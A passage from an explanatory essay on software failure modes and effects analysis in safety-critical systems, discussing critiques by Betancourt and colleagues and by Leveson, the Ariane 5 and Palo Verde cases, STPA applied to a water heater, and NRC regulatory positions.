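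Missing rows are more dangerous than invented ones, because a reviewer can check and delete an invented row but has nothing to check when a row is missing. For the tank, the team could set the rows in advance by giving the model a grid of four modules and five failure modes and asking it to fill in all 20 rows, which would make any gap obvious. The team could then use a dependency graph or a simulation to check the effects the model proposes. Neither step would help with a module that is missing from the design documents, or with interference that nobody has drawn.

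### Evidence from products in service

None of these studies followed a product into service to see whether software FMEA had made it safer. The experience reports have no comparison group, and projects where the method found nothing are less likely to be published. The experiments count the requirements or hazards listed, but listing more of them does not necessarily make a machine safer.

A rough calculation shows why nobody has filled this gap. Suppose products of a certain kind have an average of two safety-related software failures in their first five years, and FMEA would reduce that to one. With n products in each group, the expected difference between the groups is n failures. If failures occur at random, the typical chance variation in that difference is √(3n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, the difference has to be about 2.8 times the chance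 variation:

n / √(3n) = 2.8, so n ≈ 24.

The trial would therefore need about 48 products, each developed by a team that agrees to have its safety analysis assigned at random. Real products differ in size and difficulty, which would raise that number. If the researchers counted serious accidents instead, and FMEA reduced the share of products that have one from 5% to 2.5%, they would need about 900 products in each group.

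In a cheaper experiment, researchers would plant known mistakes in several designs and ask professional teams to analyse them, some with FMEA and some with an ordinary design review of the same length. They could count how many planted mistakes each team found, and how many dangerous effects it had protected against without finding the mistake. The second count matters because an independent cut-out keeps the tank safe even if nobody discovers why the reading froze.

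## Whether FMEA can find software faults at all

An experiment with planted mistakes would test whether software FMEA can find faults, which its critics already doubt on theoretical grounds. Some think software has too many possible faults for an analyst to find the real ones. Others think software often causes accidents while doing exactly what its specification requires, so a search for failures would miss the causes of those accidents.

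### Too many possible faults

The argument about numbers comes from Betancourt and colleagues, who wrote their 2011 study for the NRC and the French nuclear safety institute IRSN. NRC's safety advisers wanted to know whether software FMEA could identify critical software failures. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A program has far too many possible faults for anyone to list.
2. Almost none of them are in the finished program, and nobody knows which ones are.
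3. Grouping the faults into a few failure modes does not help, because analysts cannot reliably trace the effects of a failure mode through software.
4. FMEA therefore adds only marginally to a regulator's confidence in finished software.

The number of possible software faults is enormous. A system that shuts down a nuclear reactor typically has more than 50 inputs, each with more than 100 possible values. Even 50 inputs with 100 values each can combine in 100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ ways. For each combination, the system should either shut the reactor down or leave it running, so there are at least 10¹⁰⁰ possible faulty programs that are each wrong for exactly one combination. Checking that many programs at ten billion a second would take about 3 × 10⁸² years. If the program also remembers earlier inputs, the number of possible faults has no limit, because a fault can first appear after any number of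 clock ticks.

The water heater has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its program receives a whole-number temperature from 0 to 99 °C and answers "on" or "off". Then 100 possible programs are wrong at exactly one temperature, and 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 10³⁰, are wrong at one or more. The program with the faulty "equals 60" instruction is in the second group because it does not switch the heater off at any temperature from 61 to 99.

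But all 10³⁰ programs can go wrong in only two ways, by outputting "on" when the output should be "off" or "off" when it should be "on". An analyst who fills in those two rows has covered every program without knowing which one is in the heater. The number of programs therefore rules out listing faults one by one, but an FMEA based on outputs does not require that.

The point about unknown faults is harder to answer. If engineers knew which faults a program contained, they would correct them, and FMEA gives them no way to identify the real ones. Hardware is different because relay contacts wear. Given enough heaters, some relays will weld, so the row for a welded relay describes a failure that will happen. A programming mistake that nobody made will never cause a failure, however long the program runs. Many rows in a software FMEA therefore describe failures that will never occur, and the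 team may pay for protection against them anyway. This is a fair complaint about cost, but the team can't know which rows are safe to leave out.

### Effects that nobody can trace

Betancourt and colleagues accept that analysts can group faults by their effects, and they propose four failure modes themselves. But they object that the analyst then cannot tell how each mode would affect the rest of the program.

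Suppose module A sends a value late to module B. The delay has no effect if B detects it and can run without a few values, but the result may be catastrophic if B runs on schedule with the old value. The effect depends on B's code, the timing of both modules and everything the program has done before. A real system may have hundreds of modules that exchange hundreds of items of data.

Errors can also spread along paths that the designers did not intend. A division by zero interrupts the program, and an overflow in the memory that stores return addresses can send the processor to the wrong instructions. The design diagram may not show these paths or the interference between modules that share resources.

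Betancourt and colleagues conclude that the analyst has to assume the worst case, in which any failure of a module could stop the whole system from performing its safety function. The FMEA then shows only that many faults might defeat the system, which a regulator already knew. The assumption is more useful to a designer, because it is a reason to fit a thermal cut-out that works whatever the program does.

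### Four faults that FMEA supposedly could not find

The study's evidence is four real cases. Earlier sections described three of them: the Bruce-4 refuelling machine, the first Ariane 5 flight and the Palo Verde reactor protection software. The fourth occurred on 15 January 1990, when one of AT&T's long-distance switching systems in New York failed intermittently and caused a major outage across the national telephone network. A programmer had misplaced a "break", an instruction that ends one branch of a decision in the C programming language.

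Betancourt and colleagues argue that FMEA could not have identified any of the four faults. For each case, the table adds a row that an analyst could have written without knowing about the fault. These rows are reconstructions and do not come from the study.

| Case | Fault | Possible FMEA row |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce-4 | Computer recorded the wrong place to return to after an interruption | Brake releases while the machine is locked onto a fuel channel |
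| AT&T | Misplaced "break" instruction | A switching system keeps dropping out of service |
| Ariane 5 | Number too large for its 16-bit format | Both inertial units stop sending attitude data |
| Palo Verde | Software kept the last good value after both input cards failed | Channel does not signal for a shutdown when it should |

Betancourt and colleagues give much the same two reasons in every case. They are right that FMEA offers no way to single out the fault from all the other possible ones. Their second reason, that FMEA does not analyse the source code, is too sweeping, because a detailed software FMEA follows variables through the code, as they acknowledge in an appendix.

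An FMEA might have come close to finding the Ariane 5 fault. An analyst would have assumed that the horizontal velocity value was out of range, followed it to the conversion, and seen that the resulting exception shut down the processor. But the project's engineers already knew that the conversion was unprotected, and without the Ariane 5 trajectory, an FMEA would not have shown them that it needed protection.

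Palo Verde is better evidence for the critics. An analyst who asked what happens when both input cards fail might have relied on the system requirements and written "channel trips". That row would have been wrong and would have made the plant look safer than it was. To find the mistake, the analyst would have had to check the software specification or the code, or run a test with both cards disabled. Betancourt and colleagues ask when an analyst can trust design documents enough to base an FMEA on them, but they leave the question open.

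### Protection without finding the fault

Peter Goddard argues that software FMEA should check whether the system stays safe when something goes wrong, rather than find faults. The study by Betancourt and colleagues does not really contradict this, because it covers only regulatory assurance and leaves out the use of FMEA during development, where they accept that it has helped.

Ariane is a good test of Goddard's answer. Under the usual rule of one failure at a time, the row would be "one inertial unit stops sending attitude data", and its effect would be "standby unit takes over". But an analyst who does not count identical software as a backup has to change the row to "both units stop sending attitude data", and the effect becomes the loss of the rocket. The analyst can write that row without knowing about the overflow, the exception or the trajectory.

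The argument is that a team in the early 1990s could have written the row. Nobody has shown that one would have, and hindsight makes the row easy to write. The project's engineers were thinking of random hardware failures, so they would probably have listed the standby unit as protection and stopped there.

The row would also have been only a first step. Goddard warned that detecting a discrepancy is "miles away" from isolating it correctly and recovering from it. The heater can switch off and a reactor can shut down, but a rocket that has just taken off has no safe state. Ariane's designers would have needed a different kind of backup or, as the inquiry later recommended, units that kept sending their best estimate.

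Both sides can therefore be right. FMEA could not have revealed that the number would overflow, but the designers could have protected the rocket without knowing that it would. A regulator judging a finished shutdown system, however, needs to know how likely it is to fail. The failure "does not shut down the reactor when it should" is obvious before the analysis starts, and filling in its row in the FMEA table does not show how likely it is.

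### No basis for requiring it

NRC's staff returned to the subject in 2014. According to NRC's *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls*, they found six methods of software FMEA, all adapted from methods for hardware. They found no sound technical basis for requiring applicants to use any of them and recommended no change to the regulations.

The developers of the six methods disagree about how to do the analysis. Nathaniel Ozarin argues for analyzing the code, because analysts at higher levels rely more on what the designers intended and less on what the program does. Palo Verde is an example of this problem. Goddard, who had worked at both levels, thought the detailed analysis of code was too laborious. Herbert Hecht and colleagues point out that different analysts can divide the same program into different functions, and that an analyst who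 examines one variable at a time misses mistakes that affect several at once.

NRC gives four reasons for calling the contribution to software assurance marginal:

- The number of possible faults is large, and other functions can mask their effects.
- There is no standard process, and some methods work only for certain programming languages.
- The effect of a fault can depend on timing and on very specific circumstances.
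- The methods do not identify faults that arise from interactions between systems, or between a system and its surroundings.

The complaint about standards is partly mistaken, because NRC lists SAE's recommended practice among the hardware standards even though the practice also covers software FMEA. The complaint about interactions is more serious and has some practical support. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, studied other methods of hazard analysis because some digital systems in nuclear plants had behaved unexpectedly even after extensive FMEAs. NRC does not say how many systems were involved, so this shows only that an extensive FMEA can miss problems.

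Betancourt and colleagues report that Finland's radiation and nuclear safety authority took a milder position in 2002. It held that FMEA alone cannot provide the evidence needed to approve critical software in a nuclear plant, and that analysts should combine it with other methods.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, raises a more basic objection, which would apply even if a program had only a handful of possible faults:

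1. A component fails only if it does not meet its specified requirements.
2. In many accidents every component meets its requirements, and the danger comes from how the components interact.
3. FMEA starts from component failures, so it does not lead the analyst to these accidents.

Leveson's main example is Mars Polar Lander, whose software stopped the engines when it received a landing signal, as required. Another example is a computer-controlled chemical reactor in Britain. Nobody had told the programmers that the water valve had to open before the catalyst valve, and they apparently assumed the order did not matter.

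Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties. A heater that often switches itself off for no reason is unreliable but safe, while a program can follow a dangerous specification perfectly for years. Leveson considers FMEA a reliability method that is "not appropriate for safety analysis".

*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) illustrates the same point with two overlapping circles, one for scenarios that begin with a failure and one for unsafe scenarios. An FMEA covers only part of the overlap, because it considers failures one at a time. The analyst also has to examine many harmless failures, such as the filter module that reads too high and leaves the factory tank cold.

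How much this matters depends on how common such accidents are. Leveson writes that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. This is a judgement from long experience and isn't backed by a published count. The supporting data are 387 software errors that Lutz studied, which came from tests of two spacecraft, not from accidents. The Therac-25 overdoses, which happened before those twenty years, did involve coding errors.

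The objection also depends on what counts as a failure. Analysts who compare a program's output with its specification will find no failure in the lander's software, because it did what the specification said. If they instead compare the output with what the machine needs to stay safe, "stops the engines 40 metres up" is an ordinary case of unwanted output. The earlier row for the 737 MAX is based on this second standard, since it lists nose-down commands that the aircraft did not need.

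An FMEA can therefore include software that meets its specification. But the analyst must find another way to work out what the machine needs, and the FMEA worksheet offers little help with that.

### STPA on the water heater

Leveson's alternative, STPA, starts from the hazards and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015), in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*, set out the steps for software. Applied to the domestic water heater, with its faulty instruction corrected, they go roughly like this:

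1. Name the accidents to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the heater, the accidents are scalds and fires. The hazards are overheated water and an element that is on with no water around it.
2. Draw the control loop. The controller commands the relay, the relay powers the element, and the sensor reports the temperature back to the controller.
3. Take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.
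4. List what the controller would have to know to avoid each unsafe command, and compare that with what it does know.
5. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and write a requirement that prevents it.

For the command to heat, the third step might give this table.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when safety requires it | Heating never starts | Cold water; no hazard |
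| Given when it is unsafe | Heating starts in a drained tank | Element overheats; possible fire |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Heating starts before the tank has refilled | The same |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Heating continues past 60 °C | Scalding water |

The fourth step concerns what STPA's developers call the process model, the controller's internal picture of the machine. Thomas writes that software and human errors frequently result from an incorrect process model. The heater's controller knows only the temperature. Whether heating is safe also depends on whether the tank is full, which makes four combinations:

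| | Tank full | Tank drained |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 °C | Safe to heat | Unsafe to heat |
| 60 °C or above | Unsafe to heat | Unsafe to heat |

The controller cannot distinguish the two cases in the top row. Suppose a plumber drains the tank for a repair and then switches the power back on. The sensor reports the air temperature, 20 °C, the program commands heating because 20 is less than 60, and the relay closes. Every part has worked correctly, but the bare element overheats. The thermal cut-out might not act in time, because the air around it warms more slowly than the element.

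The resulting requirement is "do not heat unless water covers the element", which the designers could meet with a water-level switch. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues then use formal verification and tests to check whether the program obeys such requirements. This step is essential because STPA alone does not show that the programmers have followed the requirements.

### What each method would miss

An analyst using FMEA could also have thought of the drained tank. SAE advises analysts to trace each failure in every operating mode, so a row for unwanted heating might have included an empty tank. But an analyst who goes through the heater part by part has no particular reason to think of the plumber, because no part has failed. In STPA, the analyst considers when a normal command would be dangerous, which leads quite directly to the drained tank.

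FMEA has the advantage for parts outside the control loop. The thermal cut-out takes no commands from the controller, so an STPA team might leave it off the drawing and never ask whether it has jammed. An FMEA gives every part its own rows. An STPA team might also miss the slow relay, because it causes no unsafe command until its contacts weld. A careful team could find both problems, since STPA includes broken parts among the causes of unsafe control, but it has no list of parts to work through. FMEA also covers failures that are merely annoying, such as having no hot water, and Thomas considers it useful for improving the reliability of physical components.

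These comparisons follow from how the two methods work, and real analysts may do better or worse. In the trial on a car's collision avoidance system, each method missed hazards that the other found.

Both methods are weak where the drawing of the system is wrong, and neither will reveal interference between modules that nobody has drawn, except by luck. The argument about numbers also applies to STPA, which gives engineers no better way to pick the real fault out of 10¹⁰⁰ possible ones. Replacing FMEA with STPA therefore does not answer Betancourt and colleagues. STPA helps engineers decide what the software must never do, but they still have to find out whether it could do those things.

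### What the US nuclear regulator accepts

The NRC has long accepted FMEA for hardware. Plant designers use it to show that a safety system will still work after any single detectable failure combined with all undetectable failures. The NRC does not require an equivalent analysis of the software. It notes that FMEA does not address common-cause failures from engineering mistakes, and a programming mistake copied into every channel can cause such a failure.

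The agency's researchers have since moved towards broader hazard analysis. NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* explains that digital systems more often malfunction because of how people designed and developed them, and that their internal connections are harder to see than wires and pipes. It therefore gives reviewers a basis for judging an applicant's whole hazard analysis, including weaknesses in the organisation and its methods. NRC's staff had come to accept much of Leveson's objection. They wrote in 2014 that a safety function can degrade "even when no component of the system fails".

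According to NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research*, updated in May 2026, NRC still reviews digital systems mainly against engineering standards for design and quality and its policy of defence in depth, which calls for several layers of protection. The document lists 2021 guidance on using diversity to deal with hidden design defects that could disable several channels at once. In September 2025, NRC researchers published criteria for judging assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

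The staff expect more applicants to use STPA and are studying whether, and within what limits, evidence from it could replace traditional diversity. As of May 2026 this was a research question, not a licensing rule. The equivalent for the water heater would be asking an inspector to accept a good STPA instead of a thermal cut-out.
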